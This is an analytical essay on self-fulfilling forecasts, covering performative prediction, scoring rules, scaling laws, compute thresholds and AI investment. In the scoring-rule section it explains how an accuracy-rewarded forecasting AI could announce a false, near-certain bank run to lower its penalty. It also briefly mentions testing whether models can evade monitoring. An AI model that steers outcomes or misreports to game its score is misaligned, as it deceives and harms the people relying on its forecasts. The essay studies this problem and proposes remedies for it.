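The economist Oskar Morgenstern thought in 1928 that economic forecasting was impossible. According to the survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), he argued that any forecast published with enough authority would cause economic activity that made it wrong.

*The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) distinguishes private predictions, which influence nothing, from public ones. In its model, producers decide how much to supply partly based on a published price forecast P, and R(P) is the price that results after everyone has reacted to the forecast. A public forecast is correct if R(P) = P. The paper shows that such a forecast exists if prices stay within fixed limits and R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the resulting price jump.

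For a forecast of a single number, the proof can be drawn in a square, with every possible forecast along the bottom and every possible outcome up the side. Forecast and outcome are equal on the diagonal from the bottom left corner to the top right. The reaction is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right edge, showing the outcome each forecast produces. It starts on or above the diagonal, because no outcome can be lower than the lowest forecast, and ends on or below it, because no outcome can be higher than the highest forecast. The line must therefore touch the diagonal somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true. This argument doesn't apply to the response A = 2 + T, because the wait has no upper limit, so the line can run parallel to the diagonal forever.

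In the same year the social scientist Herbert Simon made a similar argument about elections. Some voters may switch to the candidate who is expected to win (a bandwagon effect), while others may switch to the expected loser (an underdog effect). Suppose a candidate would get 52% of the vote if the published forecast were a tie, and gains half a point for every point the forecast is above 50%. If a pollster publishes 52%, the candidate gets 53%. A forecast of 54% would be correct, but two of those points would come from the forecast itself. With an underdog effect of the same size, the correct forecast is about 51.3%. The size of these effects in real elections is unsettled. Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions* that published studies differ on the strength of both.

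Publishing a forecast adds more difficulty than Grunberg and Modigliani concluded. They thought the main difficulty was making an accurate private forecast, and that publishing it added little. *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions* (Palacio-Vera, 2023) points out that the forecaster has to know the whole public reaction to her forecast, including how far people will believe her, so a correct forecast might exist without anyone being able to find it. *On the predictability of economic events* (Jordan, 1980) found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless the forecaster bases it on a very narrow class of data.

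Palacio-Vera's model divides people into "hermits", who do the opposite of what they expect others to do, and "trackers", who do the same. Drivers who avoid a road because they expect it to be busy are hermits, and depositors in a bank run are trackers. In a group of trackers, a public forecast that everyone believes can come true even if no correct private forecast was possible, because the public forecast determines what people do. AI companies that spend because they expect their rivals to spend are trackers. A credible forecast might determine how much they all spend, though not whether the spending produces AGI.

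### When reactions jump

Governments often act when a forecast crosses a threshold, which breaks the continuity condition. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives a simplified example from the Covid-19 pandemic. If the forecast probability of many infections is above one half, policymakers impose social distancing, which prevents the infections. Otherwise they do nothing and many people fall ill, so no probability the forecaster could publish is correct.

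AGI could produce the same problem. Suppose AGI will take 25 years if governments halt development and 8 if they don't, and they halt it only if the accepted forecast is under 10 years. Any forecast they accept will then be wrong. Boeken and colleagues propose forecasting each case separately, as 8 years without a halt and 25 with one. Both statements can be correct however governments respond. Lifland and colleagues' timeline is partly a forecast of this kind, because it assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. But the method works only if the stated conditions cover every way the forecast affects the outcome, and assuming no slowdown doesn't account for investors who spend more because they read the timeline.

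### Stable forecasts and good ones

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the problem into machine learning. Suppose a bank's model estimates that an applicant is likely to default on a loan, so the bank charges her a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the bank later retrains the model on its records, those records include the effects of the earlier model.

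Perdomo and colleagues call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data it helped produce would leave it unchanged. Their counterpart to b, "sensitivity", measures how much the data can shift when the model changes. They proved that repeated retraining settles on a single stable model if the sensitivity is below a limit that depends on how the designers measure error. For the straight-line model of AGI, with squared error, b must lie between −1 and 1. If feedback is stronger, or if a small change in the model can make the data jump, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, a prediction of 1 produces an outcome of 0 and a prediction of 0 produces an outcome of 1, so retraining flips the model between the two forever.

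A stable forecast need not be the most accurate one, as a simplified version of another of their examples shows, with invented numbers. An event has a 70% chance of happening if the forecaster announces 50%, and each point she adds to the forecast raises the real chance by a fifth of a point. A forecast of 75% is stable, because the real chance is then 75%. If she announces 83%, the real chance rises to about 77%. This forecast is wrong by more than six points, but its average squared error is slightly lower than the stable forecast's, at 0.183 instead of 0.188, because an event closer to certain is easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish two ways of predicting well, *learning* how the world is and *steering* it into a more predictable state.

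Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, found cases in which methods that search for a stable model end up with the least accurate one. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a forecaster who is allowed to randomise can always be calibrated, meaning that events given a 70% chance happen 70% of the time. This holds even when a small change in the forecast causes a sudden change in how people react. But he showed that calibrated forecasts can be useless. In his example, the real chance of an event is one percentage point above any forecast of up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. A forecaster who alternates at random between 50% and slightly more than 50% is almost perfectly calibrated, yet her forecasts explain none of the variation in what happens. If she always forecast 0%, the event would happen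 only 1% of the time, and she would nearly always be right.

Accuracy also doesn't guarantee a good result for the people affected. A lender's model can be stable and accurate while the high interest rates it leads to ruin borrowers who would have repaid a cheaper loan. Likewise, if a forecast of AGI in 10 years comes true, people might have had less time for safety research than if they had believed a longer forecast.

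Most forecasters don't know how strong the reaction to their forecast will be. *Forecasting with Feedback* (2023) shows that the most accurate forecast is then generally biased, because of a trade-off between bias and variance. The AGI model can illustrate this. Suppose AGI takes A = 6 + bT years when the published forecast is T years, and b is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.6. If the forecaster publishes 10 years, AGI takes either 8 or 12, which averages 10, so her forecast is unbiased. If she publishes 9 years, AGI takes either 7.8 or 11.4, which averages 9.6, so her forecast is too short. But its mean squared error is 3.6 instead of 4, because the unknown b multiplies a smaller number and the outcome varies less.

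These results don't apply directly to AGI forecasts. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, describes the field as a search for algorithms that work well on the data that results from their use. A bank can issue thousands of loans, see who defaults and retrain its model. AGI will arrive at most once, and until then forecasters can compare their timelines only with intermediate progress. They are more like Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster, who has to know in advance how people will react to the forecast.

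### Why rewarding accuracy can reward steering

People who want honest forecasts often pay or rank forecasters by a scoring rule. The Brier score, for example, is the squared difference between the announced probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), so lower scores are better. A forecaster who believes that rain has a 70% chance expects a penalty of 0.21 if she announces 70%, and 0.25 if she announces 90%. A rule under which honesty gives the best expected score is called *proper*. This guarantee assumes that the announcement doesn't affect the outcome.

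Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, dropped that assumption. They imagine a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run, and whose readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. They chose a reaction for which three forecasts are self-consistent, meaning that the real chance equals the announced one. Applying the Brier score to their formula gives these results:

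| Announced chance of a run | Real chance after the announcement | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.09 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.24 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.09 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The forecasts of 60% and 90% are both honest, but an AI that minimises its penalty will choose 90%, because a near-certain run is easier to predict than a doubtful one. The forecasts of 10% and 90% have the same penalty, although the difference between them matters a great deal to the depositors. The AI's penalty is lowest if it announces that a run is certain, which is untrue and makes a run more likely than any of the honest forecasts would.

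This can happen even if the AI has no wish to harm the bank. In the Newcomb experiment in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, a system trained only for accuracy would probably have learned to predict "both boxes", the prediction that players adapted to, and so left the closed box empty every time.

The problem does not depend on an unusual reaction. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it gives some outcome a probability of zero. In simulations with five possible outcomes and random reactions, the best-scoring probabilities were an average straight-line distance of 0.10 from the true ones. These were simple artificial cases, so the figure is little guide to the size of the error in practice. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, also found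 that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating events.

Better scoring rules help only partly. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to honesty as they like, but the rewards become very uneven. An expert might gain millions of dollars for accuracy when the probability is near two thirds, but only a few cents near one half. No proper scoring rule can do this with three or more possible outcomes, and forecasts of when AGI will arrive involve many. The researchers also suggest training an AI to match the outcome of its previous forecast, while treating that outcome as fixed. Under suitable conditions, this leads to self-consistent forecasts, but gives the AI no reason to prefer one of them to another. Which one it reaches depends on its initial forecast, so it could still settle on the 90% chance of a bank run.

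Competition between forecasters is another possible remedy. *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes scoring each of two predictors by how much it outperforms the other. Making the world easier to predict then helps both equally, so neither gains an advantage. In a toy experiment, models trained this way did not learn to steer outcomes, and models that already did so stopped faster than when researchers only removed the incentive.

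None of these schemes would have much effect on forecasts from the heads of AI laboratories, whose main reward for predicting a short timeline is investment rather than a good score.

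## Can scaling laws make themselves true?

A laboratory seeking investment can support its timeline with a scaling law, which looks more solid than a date because researchers can check the curve against past training runs. People who suspect that such curves are self-fulfilling usually cite Moore's law, the forecast that the number of components on a computer chip will keep doubling. Chip makers planned around the forecast and kept it roughly true for about fifty years.

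### How Moore's law became a timetable

In 1965 Gordon Moore, head of research at the American chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, looked at the number of components per chip that made each component cheapest. That number had roughly doubled every year since the first chips, and Moore expected it to keep doubling every year for another ten years, from about 60 to about 65,000. By 1975 the industry had come fairly close, and he lowered the forecast to a doubling every two years.

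This was an extrapolation from a handful of points. It became a timetable mainly in the 1990s, when American chip makers began publishing a shared roadmap, which companies in Europe and Asia later joined. A new generation of chips needs new lenses, chemicals and design software, mostly from different suppliers, and a lens that is ready two years before everything else has no buyers. The roadmap gave all the suppliers the same dates and listed the unsolved problems, much like the lithography workshop that Beckert described.

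In their 1998 article, which also discusses membranes, Van Lente and Rip argued that Moore's law turned from a description into a requirement because each company expected its rivals to keep to the curve and feared falling behind. MacKenzie had made a more general argument earlier in the 1990s. Engineers must choose a target for a machine that they will sell in several years' time. If they aim too low, competitors will beat the machine, and if they aim too high, it may not work. So they aim for roughly where the past trend would put the competition, and when everyone does this, the trend continues. Moore said in 1996 that his law had more or less become a self-fulfilling prophecy.

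The roadmap's dates were influential but inaccurate. The 1994 edition scheduled chips with 130-nanometre features for 2004, but manufacturers were making them by about 2001. One likely reason is that companies tried to beat the official date. If so, the forecast was about three years off partly because it changed what companies did.

Keeping the trend going also took more and more research. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, estimates that doubling chip density came to require about 18 times as much research effort as it had in the early 1970s. Density grew by about 35% a year throughout. If growth is proportional to research effort, as their measure implies, an industry that had kept its research staff at the 1971 level would by the end have been increasing density by only about 2% a year, a rate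 that takes about 36 years to double it. So the trend continued only because companies kept deciding to hire more researchers.

It is harder to say whether belief in Moore's law caused those decisions. Better chips sold well, so companies would have paid for much of this research even if Moore had published nothing. Belief probably mattered most in coordinating suppliers, since a lens maker can't work out from the prospect of profit when the chemicals will be ready. MBI Deep Dives' *Scaling Law Skepticism* quotes the historian Chris Miller, who gives people in manufacturing, supply chains and marketing as much credit for Moore's law as he gives physicists and engineers.

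The same industry also made a forecast that failed. For decades, shrinking transistors had also made chips faster, and around 2000 Intel designed its Pentium 4 processors expecting them to eventually reach about 10 gigahertz. The processors got too hot, and the line ended at 3.8 gigahertz. Transistors could still shrink, but shrinking them no longer cut their power use enough to let them run much faster. Intel had as much reason to pursue speed as density, so the outcomes probably differed because of physics, not because of how strongly anyone believed in the forecasts. Even for density, belief in the schedule wasn't enough to keep Intel on it. Its 10-nanometre chips reached high-volume production about three years late, and its Taiwanese competitor TSMC overtook it.

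### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

In AI, the belief that larger models would work better came before the scaling laws. MacKenzie (2026), in *AI's Scale*, describes how supporters of neural networks, the type of program behind today's language models, spent decades on the margins of AI research because their networks often worked badly. One of them, Geoffrey Hinton, later concluded that the networks had mainly been too small. In 2012 Hinton and two students won an image-recognition contest with a network that ran on two graphics chips in a bedroom. Its error rate was 40% lower than the best conventional rival's. Altman recalls that OpenAI's founders had a "religious" level of belief that such networks would keep improving with scale.

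OpenAI therefore built larger and larger language models, which gave its researchers the data to check whether the belief was right. The belief led to the test but didn't determine its result, because the models could have stopped improving. In this essay, MacKenzie describes scaling laws as empirical generalisations that may break down. He coined the term "Barnesian performativity", but doesn't apply it to scaling laws here.

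Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues published the results in January 2020, in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. When neither the size of the model nor the amount of text held it back, its error followed a simple formula:

L(C) = (C₀/C)^0.050

L is the model's error, C is the compute used to train it, and C₀ is a constant the researchers fitted to their data. Ten times the compute cuts the error by about 11%, since 10^(−0.05) is about 0.89. To make such a small exponent easier to grasp, Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* defines accuracy as one divided by the error, so accuracy grows as the twentieth root of compute. Doubling the accuracy would take 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute.

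The paper also advised developers with ten times the compute to make their model about 5.4 times as large but train it on only about 1.9 times as much text. Several of the largest models of the next two years fitted this advice. They had hundreds of billions of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), but their developers trained them on only about 300 billion tokens (word fragments).

In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models and found that the 2020 advice was wrong. Model size and training text should grow at about the same rate, roughly 3.2 times each for ten times the compute. To test this, they built Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. It did better on most tests than DeepMind's earlier model Gopher, which used about the same compute but had four times as many parameters and about a fifth of the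 text. Developers had spent a great deal of money following the 2020 advice, but their spending did not make it any more correct.

Hoffmann and colleagues used a formula with separate terms for size and data:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is a floor, the error that remains however large the model is, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training data grow. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND. As Lu (2026), in *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings*, shows, dividing a fixed budget between N and D in the best way then gives

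L(C) ≈ E + K·C^(−κ), where κ = αβ/(α + β)

and K is another constant.

Later researchers corrected both papers. Tomer Porian and colleagues traced the 2020 paper's advice largely to technical choices, such as leaving out the compute used by a model's final layer and not tuning the training settings separately for small models. Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research institute Epoch AI reconstructed the data behind the 2022 formula and found that the published constants fitted the data badly. They estimated E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.35 and β = 0.37 instead.

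These constants make κ about 0.18, so ten times the compute removes about a third of the error above the floor. But a model like Chinchilla has a total error of 1.97, of which only about 0.16 is above the floor, so the total falls by less than 3%, not the familiar 11%. The 2020 formula that gives 11% can't hold forever, because it has no floor and would eventually bring the error down to zero. It is a reasonable description of the models that Kaplan and colleagues had measured, but a poor guide to much larger ones.

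### The curve and the calendar

Investors who trust a scaling law can bring forward the date at which developers reach a given point on the curve, without changing the curve itself. How far they bring it forward depends on how fast they let training compute grow:

| Growth in training compute per year | Time to reach 10 times the compute | Time to reach a million times |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5-fold | 1.5 years | 9 years |
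| 2.5-fold | 2.5 years | 15 years |
| 1.3-fold | 8.8 years | 53 years |

The first row is close to the historical rate. MacKenzie cites an estimate that the compute used for leading models has grown four- to fivefold a year since the early 2010s. The last row is roughly what developers might manage on a fixed budget if they gained only from cheaper chips. Suppose belief in scaling persuades investors to pay for growth of 2.5-fold a year instead of 1.3-fold. Developers then reach ten times the compute about six years earlier, and the error at that point matches the curve.

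Investors' confidence may be enough to fund the next few increases in compute, but it may not sustain the current pace of growth without evidence of returns. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* expects investors who are unsure of their returns to increase spending in steps, checking the revenue from one product before paying for the next increase. Larger projects also take longer to build, so each step takes more time. *Slowdown After 2028* similarly argues that funding can't sustain the present pace beyond about 2029 unless AI has a transformative commercial success by then.

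### Could belief change the curve as well?

A scaling law describes one family of models and training methods. Belief in scale can influence which methods researchers develop, and so which curve they measure.

One way scaling laws could make themselves true is by drawing compute away from the alternatives. If laboratories spend nearly all their compute on one kind of model, it may seem to work best only because nobody has tried the others at the same scale. Neural networks themselves once looked worse than rule-based systems, partly because nobody could give them enough data and computing power. Companies today have a strong motive to look for something cheaper than scale, which should limit the problem, but they may never test a new approach that works well only in a very large model.

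Hardware strengthens this effect. In 2020 the computer scientist Sara Hooker introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available chips and software, rather than because it is the best idea. Neural networks benefited in this way when researchers found that chips designed for video games were good at multiplying large tables of numbers. Chip makers now design chips for these networks. In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), Vladimir Nesov notes that Nvidia's Rubin chips are 4.4 times as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones, whereas older chips were only twice as fast. Developers who train with less precise numbers benefit most from such a chip, which makes methods that need precise numbers look expensive by comparison. A chip maker that expects one kind of model to dominate therefore helps to make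 that happen by making that kind cheaper to train. This changes how much compute a developer gets for her money, but not how much a given amount of compute lowers the error.

Researchers also choose what to measure. They prefer tests on which larger models do better, because those tests separate strong models from weak ones. They may drop tests that show no improvement as uninformative, and the tests that remain make scale look more generally useful than it is. Biggs would call this confirmation bias, since choosing a test doesn't make any model more capable. In 2022, the organisers of a contest called the Inverse Scaling Prize began looking for tasks on which larger models did worse. They gave awards to 11, although on several of these, performance later improved again with still larger models.

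Work on efficiency is the closest parallel to Moore's law. Lu distinguishes the "logical compute" in the formula, meaning the calculation a standard version of the model would require, from the electricity and time that developers spend to get it. Progress along the curve needs ever more logical compute, so it soon becomes unaffordable unless developers keep finding cheaper ways to supply it. If they use the same resources every year and their efficiency doubles β times a year, the total logical compute after t years, as a multiple of the amount at the start, is

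1 + (2^(βt) − 1)/(β ln 2)

With a doubling every two years, the total after ten years is about 90 times the starting amount, compared with 11 times with no improvement. With Lu's exponent of 0.063, the error above the floor falls by about 25% with the doubling and 14% without it.

Engineers who expect scaling to continue have a reason to do this work, which helps scaling continue. Lu therefore compares scaling laws to Moore's law, which he says worked in practice as a "coordination device". But AI has no agreed pace like the one set by the chip industry's shared roadmap, which had dates. Lu cites one estimate that the efficiency of image-recognition training doubled every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, and another that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold in two years. Rival laboratories also keep most of their methods secret, so they can't coordinate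 as chip makers and their suppliers did.

Another danger is that people will save the law by redefining compute. Suppose a new method reaches the same error with half the compute. We can say that the old curve overestimated the compute needed, or that the new method doubled the "effective compute" and the curve still holds. Both descriptions are legitimate, but someone who always chooses the second can never find that scaling has failed. Lu partly avoids this by measuring compute against a fixed standard model.

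### Hooker's case against scale

Hooker, who formerly worked at Google DeepMind and led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, has since argued that the industry relies too much on scale. According to *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (Dubach, 2026), Hooker's essay *On the slow death of scaling* shows that small recent models often beat much larger old ones. For example, Llama-3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having about 4.5% as many parameters. Dubach adds that Hooker finds the same trend in two years of submissions to a public leaderboard.

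These comparisons are about size, but a small model can use a lot of compute if its developer trains it on enough text. Llama-3 8B trained on about 15 trillion tokens and Falcon 180B on about 3.5 trillion. By the rule C ≈ 6ND, Llama used about a fifth of Falcon's compute, although it had less than a twentieth of the parameters. It used nearly twice as much compute as BLOOM, a model 22 times its size. So part of Hooker's trend comes from developers putting their compute into data instead of size, as Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended. Still, Llama is a better model than Falcon and used about a fifth of the compute, which is a large improvement that scaling laws don't explain.

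A defender of scale can also reply that better methods and more compute work together. A laboratory that discovers a better method can apply it to a large model, and will then beat a rival that has only the method. In *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that gains increasingly came from techniques applied after initial training, but that more compute in initial training continued to help.

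Hooker's objection that scaling laws reliably predict only the error in initial training, and not what a model will be able to do, has held up better. The strongest support for it comes from Kaplan, whose name stands first on the 2020 paper and who is now Anthropic's chief science officer. In December 2026 Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published the error of Anthropic's models after initial training, before the company uses reinforcement learning to teach them to solve problems and write code. As Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports, three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same error, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on an index that combines many tests of ability. OpenAI's models show an even larger gap:

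| OpenAI model | Error after initial training | Ability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 had the lowest error of the four but was less able than o1 or o3. Someone who used the 2020 curve to predict which of these models would be best would have chosen the wrong one.

### Algorithms and compute in 2026

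Kaplan also wrote that progress in algorithms has been the main source of growth in models' capabilities in recent years. On the same day McCandlish, his co-author in 2020 and now Anthropic's chief architect, revealed that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and many with considerably fewer. These included some that advanced the state of the art. Outsiders had generally assumed much more. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that Sacks, an investor and former White House adviser, had put leading models at around 10^27 just days earlier. Nesov cautions that "most" allows exceptions, and thinks that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10^26.

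Estimates of how fast algorithms improve differ widely. An often-cited paper from 2024 found that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts the improvement at about sixfold a year, and MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) puts it at 16- to 60-fold for 2023 to 2025. A reader of the LessWrong version objected that this last result depends heavily on a few inefficient models, such as Grok 3, whose developers had used huge amounts of compute to make up for weaker methods, so almost any later model looked like a great advance.

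Whether algorithms "dominate" also depends on how fast compute grows. If compute grows 4.5-fold a year and algorithms improve threefold, algorithms account for about 42% of the combined growth, measured in logarithms. If compute grows 2.5-fold and algorithms improve sixfold, their share is 66%. *My picture of the present in AI* gives a guess of 60% to 80% for the actual share.

But the two causes are hard to separate. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods help only large models. In an invented example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25. A researcher with few chips would hardly notice the advantage, and a laboratory that knew about it would gain little without the compute to use it. Laboratories also need compute to find new methods,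 because many of the ideas they test fail. Kaplan still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, although the amount used in any single training run has become a poor measure of the result.

Belief in scaling may therefore have helped AI advance in a way that the scaling law didn't describe. Investors paid for chips because they expected larger training runs to produce better models. Laboratories then used many of those chips for experiments, reinforcement learning and generating training data, and the methods they found made the largest runs less necessary. If so, investors got the progress they were promised, but partly for a different reason. Nobody has published the figures needed to test this explanation, such as how much of each laboratory's compute went into experiments and what it would have discovered with half as much. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress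 has sped up* found that its index of the best models' abilities grew almost twice as fast in the two years up to late 2025 as in the two years before. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which laboratories train with much more reinforcement learning. That timing fits the explanation, but reasoning models could also have come from an idea that took little compute to discover.

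### Compute thresholds in law

Lawmakers have built into several laws the assumption that more training compute makes a model more capable. They wanted to regulate the most capable models, and they used compute to identify them because developers can estimate it before training. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer trained it with more than 10^25 operations. Californian and New York laws set the threshold at 10^26, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of Anthropic's disclosure.

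The consequences for a developer are considerable. Under the European Act, developers of the most advanced models must address risks such as cyberattacks and loss of human control. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported that the European Commission would begin enforcing these rules in August 2026. The American laws mostly cover transparency, safety plans and incident reports, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes.

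Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, asked whether a model's risks really change at any particular amount of compute, and concluded that the thresholds then in use were likely to fail. Improving algorithms are one reason. Suppose a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations. The table shows how long it takes before a developer can produce the same ability with 10^25, at the different estimated rates of progress:

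| Yearly fall in the compute needed | Time until 10^25 operations are enough |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months |

A fixed threshold therefore stops tracking a given ability within about two years, even at the slowest of these rates. It may identify the best models for longer if their developers keep using more compute. Europe's threshold probably still does, although Anthropic hasn't published the exact compute of its models. California's no longer does so reliably, since some of the Claude models that advanced the state of the art in 2026 were below it.

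This doesn't exempt Anthropic. In California a company becomes a "frontier developer" by training one model above the line, and if Nesov is right about Mythos and Fable, Anthropic has done so. But frontier developers must publish a safety report only for new models above the line, so a very capable model just below it could escape the requirement. A company that builds equally good models without ever crossing the line could escape it too. backslashN, who started the LessWrong discussion, worries about the same problem in proposed international agreements, which rely on inspectors finding every computing cluster large enough to matter.

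Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a lower American threshold of 10^25, according to 机器之心. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) quotes a post in which Sacks objected that the company's draft bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. He later described the proposed threshold as about 100 times below the leading models, but it is less than 10 times below the Claude models that used less than 10^26. His worry about start-ups is still partly justified, because chips keep getting cheaper and more companies will cross any fixed threshold, including some whose models are far from the best.

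A threshold can also change what developers do. A company that wants to avoid regulation has a reason to stop just short of 10^26 and improve the model in other ways, which would make compute a worse guide to ability than before the law. That would be counterperformativity, as when banks chose loans to suit the rating agencies' software. There is no sign that Anthropic kept its models small for this reason, and a company trying to avoid the law would be unlikely to ask for a stricter one.

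The same difficulty affects a voluntary scheme that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026. Laboratories would agree on limits for the error after initial training, and none would go below a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Chip makers used their shared curve to keep up with one another, whereas Pachocki wants laboratories to use theirs to slow down. Kaplan supports shared limits but objects to basing them on this measure alone. Customers don't pay for a low error after initial training, so a laboratory could raise it at almost no cost, for instance by changing the last stage of that training. It could also start from a smaller model and use much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may be less safe. He would add tests of the finished model's abilities and of whether it can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much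 AI is speeding up AI research.

Other proposals rely less on compute. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, treats which companies California's law should cover as a choice the state still has to make. In the same month, the Governor of California (2026), in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, recommended baseline safety standards for all AI companies. Such standards would not depend on a forecast of what a given amount of compute can do, but they would also apply to the small companies that Sacks wants to protect.

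## Have expectations of AGI moved capital and chips?

Belief in scaling can bring AGI nearer only if it leads someone to buy chips or build data centres that they otherwise wouldn't have. The largest cloud companies expect to spend more than $700 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026. It is hard to tell how much of this spending comes from expectations of AGI, because a company that expects AGI buys the same chips as one that has more customers than it can serve.

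### What companies say about their reasons

OpenAI's founders have given an unusually direct account of how expectations of AGI led them to seek more capital. During a legal dispute with Elon Musk in 2024, they wrote that in early 2017 they had tried to estimate how much compute AGI would require. They concluded that they would need billions of dollars a year, more than a charity could raise, and began planning a for-profit company. OpenAI had nothing to sell at the time, so present demand can't have been the reason. But Musk was accusing them of abandoning the charity's purpose for profit, which gave them a motive to tell the story this way.

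Mark Zuckerberg told Meta's investors in October 2025 that the company was building early so that it would be ready if superintelligence arrived soon. If superintelligence took longer, Meta would use the spare compute to improve its existing business, and at worst it would stop building for a while. So by his account, the prospect of superintelligence led Meta to build sooner, but the company had another use for the compute.

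Executives can be sued for misleading investors in company filings, which makes filings more reliable than speeches. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) examines the filings of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. Microsoft's leases on facilities it had not yet started using rose from $92.7 billion in June 2025 to $196.6 billion in March 2026, and some don't begin until 2031. These commitments don't show what Microsoft's managers believe about AGI.

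Researchers often state the link between expectations and investment as a fact. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) says, as background and without testing it, that companies have invested exponentially more in compute because of its regular relationship with performance. Bengio and colleagues say more cautiously that developers are "betting" that computing power will remain important. Some people who doubt the grander forecasts still expect the spending. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, predicted in early 2025 that the industry would build too much, because everyone had heard that they needed more compute and would race to get it.

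### What the spending adds up to

Wachter and Wachter added up capital spending by the five companies. The 2026 figure comes mostly from the companies' forecasts, and the 2027 figure is the researchers' estimate.

| Year | Capital spending by five companies | Equivalent share of US GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $155 billion | 0.6% |
| 2024 | $226 billion | 0.8% |
| 2025 | $381 billion | 1.2% |
| 2026 | $755 billion | 2.4% |
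| 2027 | $1,090 billion | 3.4% |

Investment in telecommunications peaked at about 1.5% of American GDP in the late 1990s. Some of the spending in the table is on warehouses and ordinary cloud services, but those can't explain why the total has more than tripled in two years.

The newest figures are close to this forecast. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. The four expect to spend $720–740 billion for the full year. They and Oracle have also signed contracts committing them to more than $3 trillion of spending in later years, according to *五大科技巨头承诺未来数年数据中心等领域投入超3万亿美元* (金融界, 2026), a Chinese report on the companies' disclosures. Alphabet, Google's parent, accounts for over $1 trillion of this, nearly eight times its commitments a year before. *Big Tech Now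 Spends More on AI Than It Brings In* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the five companies now spend more than their operations bring in.

AI revenue is much smaller. OpenAI's annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November 2026, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026). The company lost $10.9 billion on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026).

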